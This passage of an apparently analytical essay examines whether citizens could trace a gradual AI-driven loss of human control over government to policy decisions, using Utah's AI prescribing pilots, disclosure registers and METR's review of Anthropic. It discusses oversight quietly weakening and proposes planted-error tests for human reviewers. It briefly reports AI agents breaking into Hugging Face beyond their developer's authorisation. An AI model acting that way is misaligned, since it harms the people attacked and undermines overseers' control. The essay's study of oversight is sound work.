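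### Private choices and lawful steps

Even people who noticed the loss of control might not connect it to government. Many of the decisions to delegate would be private, such as an employer letting AI shortlist applicants or a newspaper letting it choose stories. Government would contribute by failing to prevent or limit these decisions, and that failure is as hard to trace as Congress's failure to raise the minimum wage.

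Human control may also shrink through a form of policy drift, in which a rule stays in place but has less effect. A law might require a human official to sign every decision. If the official once spent half an hour on each case and now spends ten seconds approving an AI system's recommendation, the official exercises less control under the same law, and citizens have no vote to trace the change to.

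Lawyers and judges were able to do much of the tracing in Australia and Michigan because the agencies had broken rules. Gradual disempowerment might not involve any illegality. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that companies develop AI within the law, or within its loopholes, and that the resulting systems then escape the law's reach ("legal first, *a-legal* later"). The lawful beginnings matter for tracing because a court has no reason to hold an inquiry when everyone has complied with the law.

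Veitch's stronger claim, that law can't apply to autonomous AI, doesn't follow from the fact that AI systems are not legal persons. A dog isn't a legal person either, but its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone. Legislators could similarly make companies pay for harm their systems cause. But legislators might not bother, and their inaction would leave very little evidence for voters to find.

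Ministers could also defend permissive decisions by saying, perhaps correctly, that other countries were adopting AI and that holding back would have made their own country poorer or less safe. Voters would then have to judge how much difference their government could have made. Education policy is much harder to trace than abortion law because it raises the same kind of question.

### Twenty years of officeholders

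A slow process spreads responsibility over many people. Imagine that somebody could measure human influence over government, that it starts at 100, and that it falls by 3% a year:

100 × 0.97²⁰ = 54

If human control declined at a steady rate and nearly half of it was gone after 20 years, each four-year presidential term would see a loss of only about 11% of what remained. A voter in the twentieth year who blamed the current president would be blaming one of up to five presidents who had done equally little about the decline. If the parties had taken turns in office, both would be responsible, so voters couldn't hold the responsible party to account by switching to the other.

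The early decisions would probably matter more than the later ones, because they would make AI harder to remove. They would also be the hardest to punish. When Australia's anti-corruption commission reported on Robodebt in 2026, only 11 years after the scheme began, five ministers who had handled it had already left parliament.

### Asking AI what happened

Someone who suspected a gradual loss of human control would quite likely ask an AI system to investigate, and this could help a great deal. Even for a legislative history as intricate as that of the savings and loan crisis, an AI system can now read thousands of pages of committee records in less time than it takes a person to find them. Any curious voter may soon be able to do work that once needed a newspaper's investigative team.

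But the investigation would then depend on the kind of system under investigation. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without using more AI. Asking for a second opinion helps only if it is independent. Suppose an AI adviser misses a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. Two advisers with unrelated weaknesses would both miss it 1% of the time:

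0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Two products built on the same model might miss the same cases, in which case the second opinion would add almost nothing. The company that makes the adviser may also have an interest in the answer.

People have always relied on newspapers and parties with interests of their own, but readers could compare rival newspapers, and some knew enough about local government to notice when a story was wrong. If AI had taken over most of its work, fewer people would have that knowledge.

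### An acne prescription in Utah

A small medical program in Utah shows what voters can trace when a state approves delegation openly. In autumn 2026 the state began letting an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne to adults who have not visited a doctor. The service, from a company called Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system uses photographs of the patient's face and other medical information to choose from an approved list of topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

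The program's risks are low, and some patients would otherwise wait a long time for a dermatologist or go without treatment. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The program is far from the end of human control, but it is relevant here because human supervision loosens in stages, at points that the state agreed in advance.

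A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample. The table shows how these stages apply to three patients.

| | Patient 50 | Patient 300 | Patient 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision to prescribe? | A physician | The AI | The AI |
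| Does a physician look at the prescription? | Yes, beforehand | Yes, afterwards | Only if it falls in the sample or someone reports a problem |
| Whose name is on the prescription? | A physician's | A physician's | A physician's |

The published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10% of prescriptions. According to the FAQ, two physicians must also approve each prescription at the start, and the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians before it can advance. To find out which version applied, a patient would have to read the signed agreement, which the state publishes.

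If the sample is random and covers 10% of prescriptions, patient 5,000 has a one in ten chance that a physician will ever look at a given prescription. Sampling can still protect patients as a group. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious mistake among them. A monthly sample of 100 has a 10% chance of including it, but over a year the chance of catching at least one such mistake is about 72%:

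1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72

About 12 patients would have received a wrong prescription by then, and some would presumably have complained. If a patient has a severe reaction, the state requires the company to report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

### What patient 5,000 could find out

If patient 5,000 has a bad reaction to a cream, the patient will notice it and will know that AI was involved, having signed up for an AI service. The prescription names a licensed physician as the official prescriber, even if that physician never saw the case. Drug Topics (2026) reports the same arrangement for an earlier Utah program, run by the company Doctronic, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. This gives the patient a person to hold responsible, but the patient cannot tell from the prescription whether a doctor approved it or never read it. Michigan's fraud notices had a similar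 defect, since they carried the name of a director who had not been in charge when the system began.

The patient could then easily trace the decision to government. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession must both sign each agreement. In April 2026, Zach Boyd directed the AI office and Mark Steinagel directed the licensing division. The legislature created the AI office in 2024 through a bill sponsored by Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss. A bill to expand the office's program passed the House 69 to 0 and the Senate 28 to 0 in 2026, according to the Better Utah Institute, and the governor signed it on March 18.

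A voter might still find it hard to use the names. No legislator voted against the expansion, so someone who objected to it had no incumbent opponents of it to support. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* also explains that approval of a test is not an endorsement and that the state is not responsible for what a participant does. That may be a reasonable legal position, but the participant could not have done it without the state's permission.

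Legal responsibility is still unsettled. The state says patients can still sue and companies must have insurance or be able to cover claims themselves. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether a company behind such an AI bears the responsibility a doctor normally would. Another law professor, Sara Gerke, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne program raises questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. If it needed review and did not get it, the patient might have a complaint against the federal government as well as Utah.

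### The doctors who objected

Utah's experience with Doctronic shows how an instigator can emerge before anyone is harmed. Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signing to October 2025 and the announcement to January 6, 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that the program had "quietly launched". Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter on April 20 urging the program's immediate suspension.

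The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Steinagel and Boyd argued that the program was already safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This was a fair answer about the program as it stood in April, but the agreement allowed that safeguard to be relaxed later, so it did not fully answer a complaint about where the program was heading. People who object to gradual delegation will often face this problem, because officials can point to the human who is still involved early on and to the good results so far in later stages.

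The objections may have had some influence. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office. The state has also made Doctronic's agreement stricter. Originally the company could move to lighter supervision after 250 renewals in total, with the state's approval, but now it needs 250 within each group of medicines. The public record doesn't establish that the board's letter caused this change.

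The programs can run in their present form for three years at most, because each agreement lasts up to 12 months and the state can extend it twice. If the legislature then changed the law to allow AI prescribing permanently, the special agreements would no longer be necessary, and a patient in 2035 might see AI prescribing as the normal way to get acne cream.

### If every clinic did it alone

Suppose Utah had approved nothing and clinics had bought software to draft prescriptions for their doctors to approve. At first the doctors check each draft carefully. They find few mistakes, their clinics give them more patients, and after five years they approve most drafts in a few seconds. In practice the AI now decides, much as it does for patient 5,000.

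A patient with a bad reaction could still identify the doctor and the clinic. But nobody could say when doctors had stopped deciding, because the decisions had passed to the AI gradually. No official had waived a rule, and each clinic had bought its own software. A voter who wanted to blame government would have to argue that it should have regulated how doctors use software, and then find out who had considered doing so and decided against it.

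Utah's program is easier to trace because the ordinary rules would have blocked it. Somebody had to request an exception, somebody had to grant it, and both had to write down its limits. Where the law already allows delegation, or never mentions it, nobody has to request an exception. This is probably true of much of the delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Public debate may therefore concentrate on the programs with the best records, such as the pilots described in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026), while much more delegation goes unrecorded elsewhere.

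### How this differs from the submerged state

Mettler's homeowners receive a benefit without recognising government's part in it, whereas people who use AI services may recognise the benefit but not notice a loss of human control. Government doesn't notify homeowners when it subsidises their mortgage interest, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) advertised the state's role and called the program the first of its kind in the country. Politicians have good reason to claim credit for a convenient service, and that publicity would help voters trace the decision if it later turned out badly.

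Citizens' loss of influence is also much harder to measure than their use of government programs. Mettler and Koch could ask people about 21 named programs, and a researcher with access to tax returns could check the answers. But no agency records how much influence each citizen has lost. A survey could show that people felt powerless, but not whether they were right or whether AI was the reason.

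The loss would be collective as well. A homeowner who learns about the mortgage deduction can work out what it is worth and decide to defend it, but a citizen who learns that voters as a whole have slightly less influence can't calculate so small a personal loss or recover it alone. In this respect citizens would be more like renters, who each pay a small part of their neighbours' deduction and rarely think about it. But unlike renters, who don't get the deduction, people who lose influence to AI would also enjoy its benefits, so they would have less reason to complain.

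Of Mettler's findings, those about organised interests apply most directly to AI. She found that industries that profit from tax breaks use their wealth to influence policy, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that sell AI to governments to do the same as they grow richer. These companies will know what each contract is worth, while citizens who have not noticed a loss are unlikely to organise against them.

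### Incidents that reveal a trend

The evidence supports the claim that tracing a gradual loss of control to permissive decisions would be difficult, but not that it would be impossible. Utah's agreements show that people can trace some delegation almost perfectly, and an accident can suddenly draw attention to a process that nobody had been following.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The suit came about four months after the attack, while Michigan's claimants waited 18 months for their federal lawsuit. A state government is a powerful instigator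 because it has lawyers and a legal right to demand documents.

However, because the suit is against a company, the court can decide whether OpenAI took enough care but has no reason to decide whether Congress or California's own legislature should have set stricter rules beforehand. A state that sues a company also draws attention away from anything it failed to do. Voters who followed the case closely might learn a great deal about OpenAI without learning much about which politicians had allowed it to operate as it did.

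An incident of this kind also differs from gradual disempowerment, because the agents did something their developer had not authorised. Under gradual disempowerment, most systems would do what somebody wanted, so there might be no break-in to investigate. Accidents could still help indirectly. An outage at a tax office might reveal that nobody there could do the work by hand any more, and people would then ask how that had happened. The warning would be most useful if it came while the former staff were still young enough to return.

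### Voting before the harm

Citizens can also change AI policy without tracing its effects. A voter who thinks AI is spreading too quickly can vote for a candidate who promises to slow it down, without waiting for a harm or working out who caused it. Arnold called this voting on positions. Many people already seem to have a position. The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly.

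Democratic correction doesn't always require citizens to trace harms to policy decisions, and the best argument for this is that people can act on harms they expect. Citizens have stopped things they feared before suffering from them, and legislators who expect trouble may act before anyone demands it. A politician who reads that 64% of adults are uneasy can respond even if those adults can't name a relevant vote.

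But legislators can't tell from an opinion about speed which decisions to reverse. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still be glad of a $4.99 acne service. If people object to the trend but welcome each step, a politician can promise caution in general and approve every proposal. Voters can also choose candidates by their positions only if those positions differ. Utah's legislators passed the expansion unanimously, so voters had no such choice among them, although a challenger could offer one at the next election.

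Kulveit and colleagues raise the deeper problem that voting itself might come to matter less. Voters could then do little, however well informed or worried they were. Even if they could trace the loss of control perfectly, they would learn only whom they should have voted against years earlier. Voters have the most power to act early on, when they have the least evidence that anything is wrong. David Collingridge described the same dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

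Tracing becomes more useful when people want to fix a specific problem. Utah voters who decided that a doctor should check every prescription would know which agreements to cancel, and the state can end them at any time. If clinics had made the same change one by one, those voters would need a new law, a way to enforce it, and enough doctors who still had time to check.

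## Can disclosure make these decisions visible to citizens?

Utah publishes its agreements with AI companies, so a patient could look up when doctors stop checking every prescription, but hardly any will. Disclosure helps voters trace a decision only if the information reaches them and concerns what happened or who allowed it. Researchers have tested parts of this claim in studies of social benefits since the late 1990s, but most rules on disclosing government AI are too new to have a track record.

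### Telling people about a benefit

In *Revealing the Submerged State*, Mettler describes a web-based experiment that she and Matt Guardino designed to test whether a few sentences could change people's opinions of tax breaks. They ran it in February 2008 with a nationally representative sample of 526 adults. Participants said whether they favoured the mortgage interest deduction, answered three distractor questions about sports and entertainment, read about the deduction, and then gave their opinion again. One group read only a description of how the deduction works. Another also learned that most of the money went to households with incomes of $100,000 or more.

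The description alone raised support for the deduction by 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 4, while adding who benefits lowered it by 0.72 points. Among people on low incomes who were told who benefits, opposition rose from 6.8% to 57.6%. Judging from those percentages, there were only about 59 such people, of whom 4 opposed the deduction beforehand and 34 afterwards. The second figure could therefore easily be off by 13 points, but the change is still far too large to be due to chance. People on high incomes hardly changed their minds.

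So it matters a great deal which true facts a government discloses. An agency describing its own AI system to the public can say that the system cuts a six-week wait to three days, and that might win support, as the plain description of the deduction did. Wuttke and colleagues found that people reacted very differently once they also read about the risks.

On October 1, 1999, the Social Security Administration began mailing workers nationwide an annual four-page statement of their contributions and expected benefits, timed to arrive about three months before their birthdays. Gallup surveyed 4,020 adults between November and January, when only people with birthdays early in the year had been sent one. Cook, Jacobs and Kim's *Trusting What You Know* compares respondents born in January and February with those born from April onwards, limited to the 2,458 who were the right age to get a statement.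 Because birth month is close to random, the comparison is almost an experiment.

The mailing made people slightly more confident that they would receive their benefits when they retired (a standardised effect of 0.10). It did not significantly improve their answers to 16 factual questions about Social Security. The front page assured readers that the program would still exist when they retired, so some people may have read that and skipped the rest.

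People who remembered getting a statement knew more about Social Security. But 27% remembered one, although only about 16% should have received one by then, and educated people were more likely to remember. Cook and colleagues adjusted for education and several other differences, but people who read official mail probably knew more about the program to begin with. I put more weight on the comparison by birth month, which shows a small gain in trust and no clear gain in knowledge.

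A reminder can change opinions even when it gives people no new information. In a more recent experiment, 701 small business owners answered questions about spending on the poor. Government records confirmed that all of them had received loans under the Paycheck Protection Program, which kept businesses going during the pandemic. A random half answered a question about the loans first, and their support for antipoverty programs was 6.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half's. The effect was 9.4 points for health care and 7.5 for food assistance, while the 4.0-point effect for unemployment aid was not statistically significant.

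The farmers whom Anzia and colleagues reminded of their subsidies did not come to view the programs more favorably in this way. Perhaps people feel more rescued by an emergency loan than by a payment that comes most years. The samples are also unusual in different ways, and only 0.32% of the business owners invited ended up in the study.

In both survey experiments, people gave their opinions within minutes of reading the information. The Social Security survey reached people weeks or a few months after the mailing. None of the three studies measured whom people held responsible for a policy or how they voted, so they support the first part of Arnold's chain much better than the last.

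### Why public facts stay unknown

The information Mettler and Guardino gave their participants was already public. Emily Thorson, a political scientist at Syracuse University, studies why people don't know such things. In a Niskanen Center interview about her book *The Invented State*, she said that more than half of the people she surveyed thought China owned most of the US national debt, when its share was around 10%. She thinks most of them inferred this rather than read it somewhere, because a household's debts are always owed to somebody else and China is often in the news.

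People have to guess because news reports seldom explain existing policy. Fewer than half of the articles Thorson examined that were explicitly about Medicare or immigration policy contained any basic information about the existing policy. Tax breaks get even less attention. *USA Today* mentioned the mortgage deduction in six news articles in November 2017, at the height of a debate about cutting it back. The tax agency holds an "awareness day" for the Earned Income Tax Credit every January, but between January 1 and April 15, 2019, the paper mentioned the credit in only six reports and never explained what it was.

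When Thorson asked why Social Security was in financial trouble, about a third of people said that someone had done something wrong, such as committing fraud or diverting the money, though the main reason is that the population is ageing. Thorson connects these answers to a general tendency to assume that events have a culprit. If human control over government shrank through thousands of lawful purchases, people who noticed might well blame whichever AI company was in the news.

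These mistakes are easy to correct. People in Thorson's experiments still remembered the right answer a month later, and those who learned how a policy works usually became more favourable to it. But she measured the change in attitudes straight away, and told an interviewer that she did not know whether it would last a month. She was more hopeful about what would happen if journalists explained existing policy every time they wrote about it. Corrections work best on subjects that people know little about and don't feel strongly about. AI in a benefits office is probably still such a subject, but that may soon change if the parties take sides, since partisan differences in acknowledging benefits survived SoRelle and Shanks's attempts to remove them.

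Mettler (2019), in *Making What Government Does Apparent to Citizens*, similarly argues that polarisation and distrust can stop people from responding to a policy even when government's role is plain. Her example is the Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed in March 2010 before losing the House that November. Opinion turned mostly favourable only after President Trump took office and Republicans tried to repeal the law, and by 2018 defending it was winning votes for Democrats. Thorson suspects that articles about repeal helped because they had to remind readers what the law did.

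### What governments disclose about AI

American federal agencies must keep inventories of their current and planned uses of AI and publish them where practicable. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), they have to do so at least once a year. A use counts as "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, and ensure that humans can oversee them.

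The Department of Homeland Security's inventory includes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to check faces and fingerprints against government records. The entry lists May 20, 2025 as the date the app went into operation and classes it as high-impact. It also usefully discloses that the immigration enforcement agency does not own, train, test or evaluate the models that do the matching. But in response to the form's question about monitoring for harm to people's rights, the department wrote that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" and gave no results, so someone the app had misidentified could not learn from the entry how often that happens.

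The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in February 2026 that the department had filled in all the required information. It checked whether the answers were there, not whether the systems worked. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that 66 uses of AI on an internal list were missing from the public one, and that officials had not formally justified leaving them out.

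Britain's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe a tool, its supplier, how people review its output and how to appeal. The government said in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it, though this was policy and not law. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025.

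The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, almost two years after its cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. In October 2024 the country's Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that central government organisations were using or trying out, and found about 5% of them in the register.

The European Union's AI Act would go further by giving individuals rights as well as requiring a public database. Someone harmed by a decision that relied on a high-risk system, such as one used to assess benefit claims, could demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Public authorities would have to register the high-risk systems they use, although entries for policing, migration and border control would go in a section closed to the public. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the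 European Parliament and national governments agreed to delay the high-risk requirements for uses such as benefits until December 2, 2027. It will therefore be some time before anyone can tell whether people use these rights.

There seems to be no good evidence that ordinary citizens consult any of these registers, but they may not need to if other people read them and report what they find. Arnold calls such people instigators. Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford played this role in October 2026, when they examined the Homeland Security inventory for the website *Just Security* and argued that it did not let the public assess the risks of particular systems. A register with only a few dozen such readers could still worry a minister if it contained something worth reporting.

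### Which link does each tool repair?

A benefit claimant who receives an unexpected refusal could learn different things from different kinds of disclosure.

| Tool | What the claimant could learn | What the claimant still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| A notice with the decision | AI took part in this case, and how to challenge the result | Whether the same thing happened to others |
| A public register | Which agency uses the system, and for what | Whether the system got this case wrong |
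| A named official or a recorded vote | Who allowed the agency to use it | Whether that permission caused the harm |
| An expiry date | When somebody must decide again | How that person will decide |

Australians who received a Robodebt letter knew that the government wanted money from them, but not how it had calculated the amount. If the letter had explained that the agency divided their annual income by 26, many of them could have spotted the mistake quickly. Disclosing only that the agency had used an automated system would have told them almost nothing.

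Registers can show government's role before anyone is hurt, but a register of algorithms covers only the algorithm. If the Dutch tax office had registered its risk model in 2014, lawyers might have challenged the use of nationality years earlier. Parents needed to know about both the model and the rule that made them repay the whole allowance, but the entry would probably not have mentioned the rule because it came from officials' reading of a law.

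Voters may not be able to learn from a notice or a register which politician to blame. The British template includes the role of the senior official responsible, which helps, but naming only officials could shield politicians, as Bertelli and Van Ryzin's experiments suggest. A better record would include the date the system was approved, the minister or legislators who approved it, and the law they relied on. The date matters because the person in charge now may not have been in charge when the system started, as in Michigan.

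### Permission that runs out

A legislature could pass a law letting an agency use AI to decide benefit claims for, say, five years. Before that period ended, the agency would report how many claims the system had refused, how many of those refusals were overturned on appeal, and whether its staff could still decide claims themselves. Legislators would then vote on whether to renew the permission, which would end if they did nothing.

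This reverses the advantage that Hacker saw in policy drift, because the system's supporters need a majority, while its critics only need to block one. The vote also gives newspapers a reason to explain a system that people stopped noticing years ago, as the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act did for health insurance.

American surveillance law shows that disclosure can make a decision visible to citizens even when they can't see the program it governs. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, and they pick up some Americans' messages in the process. Hardly any of those Americans could ever find out. But the power expires unless Congress renews it, and during the April 2024 renewal the House voted on whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. The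 proposal failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Anyone can look up how their representative voted, and any one of the 212 who voted no could have changed the outcome by voting yes.

In December 2023, Congress had got around an expiry date on the same power by extending it for four months in the annual defence bill, which few members wanted to oppose. An expiry date therefore needs a rule requiring a separate vote on renewal.

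The larger difficulty is making sure that legislators can refuse to renew the permission. If the agency has dismissed the people who used to decide claims, nobody would get paid once the permission lapsed, so legislators would vote to renew it. The agency would have to keep enough trained staff to take over, and show that they could by occasionally working without the system for a week. Ministers who bought the system to save money would be tempted to cut this expense.

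Legislators could not vote on everything either. American agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024. If each permission lasted five years, Congress would face about 340 renewals a year and would soon be approving them in bundles. It would have to save separate votes for systems with serious effects on people, so it matters who decides which effects are serious. At present, the agencies largely decide this themselves. Homeland Security's ELITE tool, for example, extracts people's addresses from warrants and criminal records to produce leads for immigration officers. The department lists it as presumed to be high-impact but not actually so, because officers review the leads before acting. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general wants that agency to improve how it classifies high-impact uses.

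### What the records leave out

Investigators of a failed AI system would want to see its inputs, its outputs and what an official did next. American agencies may not have kept all of that. In August 2026, the National Archives issued guidance on when agencies should preserve AI-related material. Using AI does not in itself create a record that they must keep, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). Agencies have good reason not to keep everything, such as every draft of a routine email. But Australia's royal commission could reconstruct Robodebt because the minutes and drafts from early 2015 still existed.

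Records can also be patchy where rules require them. Bracken's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that a Treasury watchdog found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks its checks on the data behind high-impact models. An auditor can find such gaps only because there is a rule to compare the records with.

No such rule covers most private delegation. Even under the EU's Act, a company that sells a high-risk hiring system would generally have to register it, but a private employer would not have to register its use of the system. New York City has regulated employers directly since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose among applicants must publish a bias audit of the tool and notify the applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found 18 published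 audits and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if the tool substantially replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An applicant who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether a person read the application, or whether software did and the employer decided that the law didn't apply.

A register could help somewhat even here. If the makers of hiring software had to publish how many local employers used it, voters could see how far the practice had spread before asking a politician to act. They still could not point to a decision that allowed the practice, only to the absence of a law.

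### Nobody agrees on how to measure human control

Under most disclosure schemes, agencies report whether a human oversees the system, and an agency can truthfully say yes for years while that oversight weakens. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An inventory entry that an agency wrote when it had enough staff could become misleading after cuts, even if the text stays the same.

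A number would be harder to misrepresent than a simple "yes" to whether officials review an AI system's recommendations, but the obvious numbers are ambiguous. Suppose officials change 10% of the recommendations in the system's first year and 2% in its fifth. They may have stopped paying attention, or the system may have improved, so fewer recommendations need changing. A fall in the time officials spend on each case would be ambiguous for the same reason.

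An agency could separate the two explanations by planting mistakes. Each year it would slip 50 recommendations it knew were wrong into the ordinary queue and count how many the officials caught before anyone acted on them. If they caught 40 in the first year and 15 in the fifth, they would have become worse at supervising, however good the system was. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts fake weapons into the images baggage screeners watch.

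This test would measure how well one office catches one kind of mistake. Adding up the results for a whole government would be much harder, and the total would miss most of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. An official might catch every planted error in a benefits queue while ministers relied on AI to decide benefits policy. Officials who knew about the test might also look harder for planted errors than for real ones. Still, voters could learn more from comparing 40 with 15 than from a box marked "yes".

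### When publishing the evidence could do harm

People sometimes can't check a claim about AI because the evidence is secret, and there may be a good reason for the secrecy. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for human control because AI systems that help build their successors could leave legislators less time to react. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research.

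Readers can see that conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. That is a serious reason, because a faster race is one of the things that worry people who want such disclosures. But removing the material also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration counted.

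METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. That is more than outsiders knew about the 66 uses of AI that Homeland Security left off its public list, which they could not have known to ask about. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and other experts can't offer a different interpretation without seeing the evidence.

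A voter or legislator would face the same difficulty in deciding whom to believe about Anthropic's own risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and other internal data.

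Some legislators have asked to see the redacted material. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not give the committee the unredacted report (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive had just proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. The evidence on how fast that is happening would help legislators consider such a limit.

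Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right, since legislatures already oversee intelligence agencies in roughly this way. The committee's members could then judge whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion and whether the law needed to change. But they could not tell their constituents what they had read, so a voter who wanted to know whether Parliament had responded sensibly would have to take the members' word for it.
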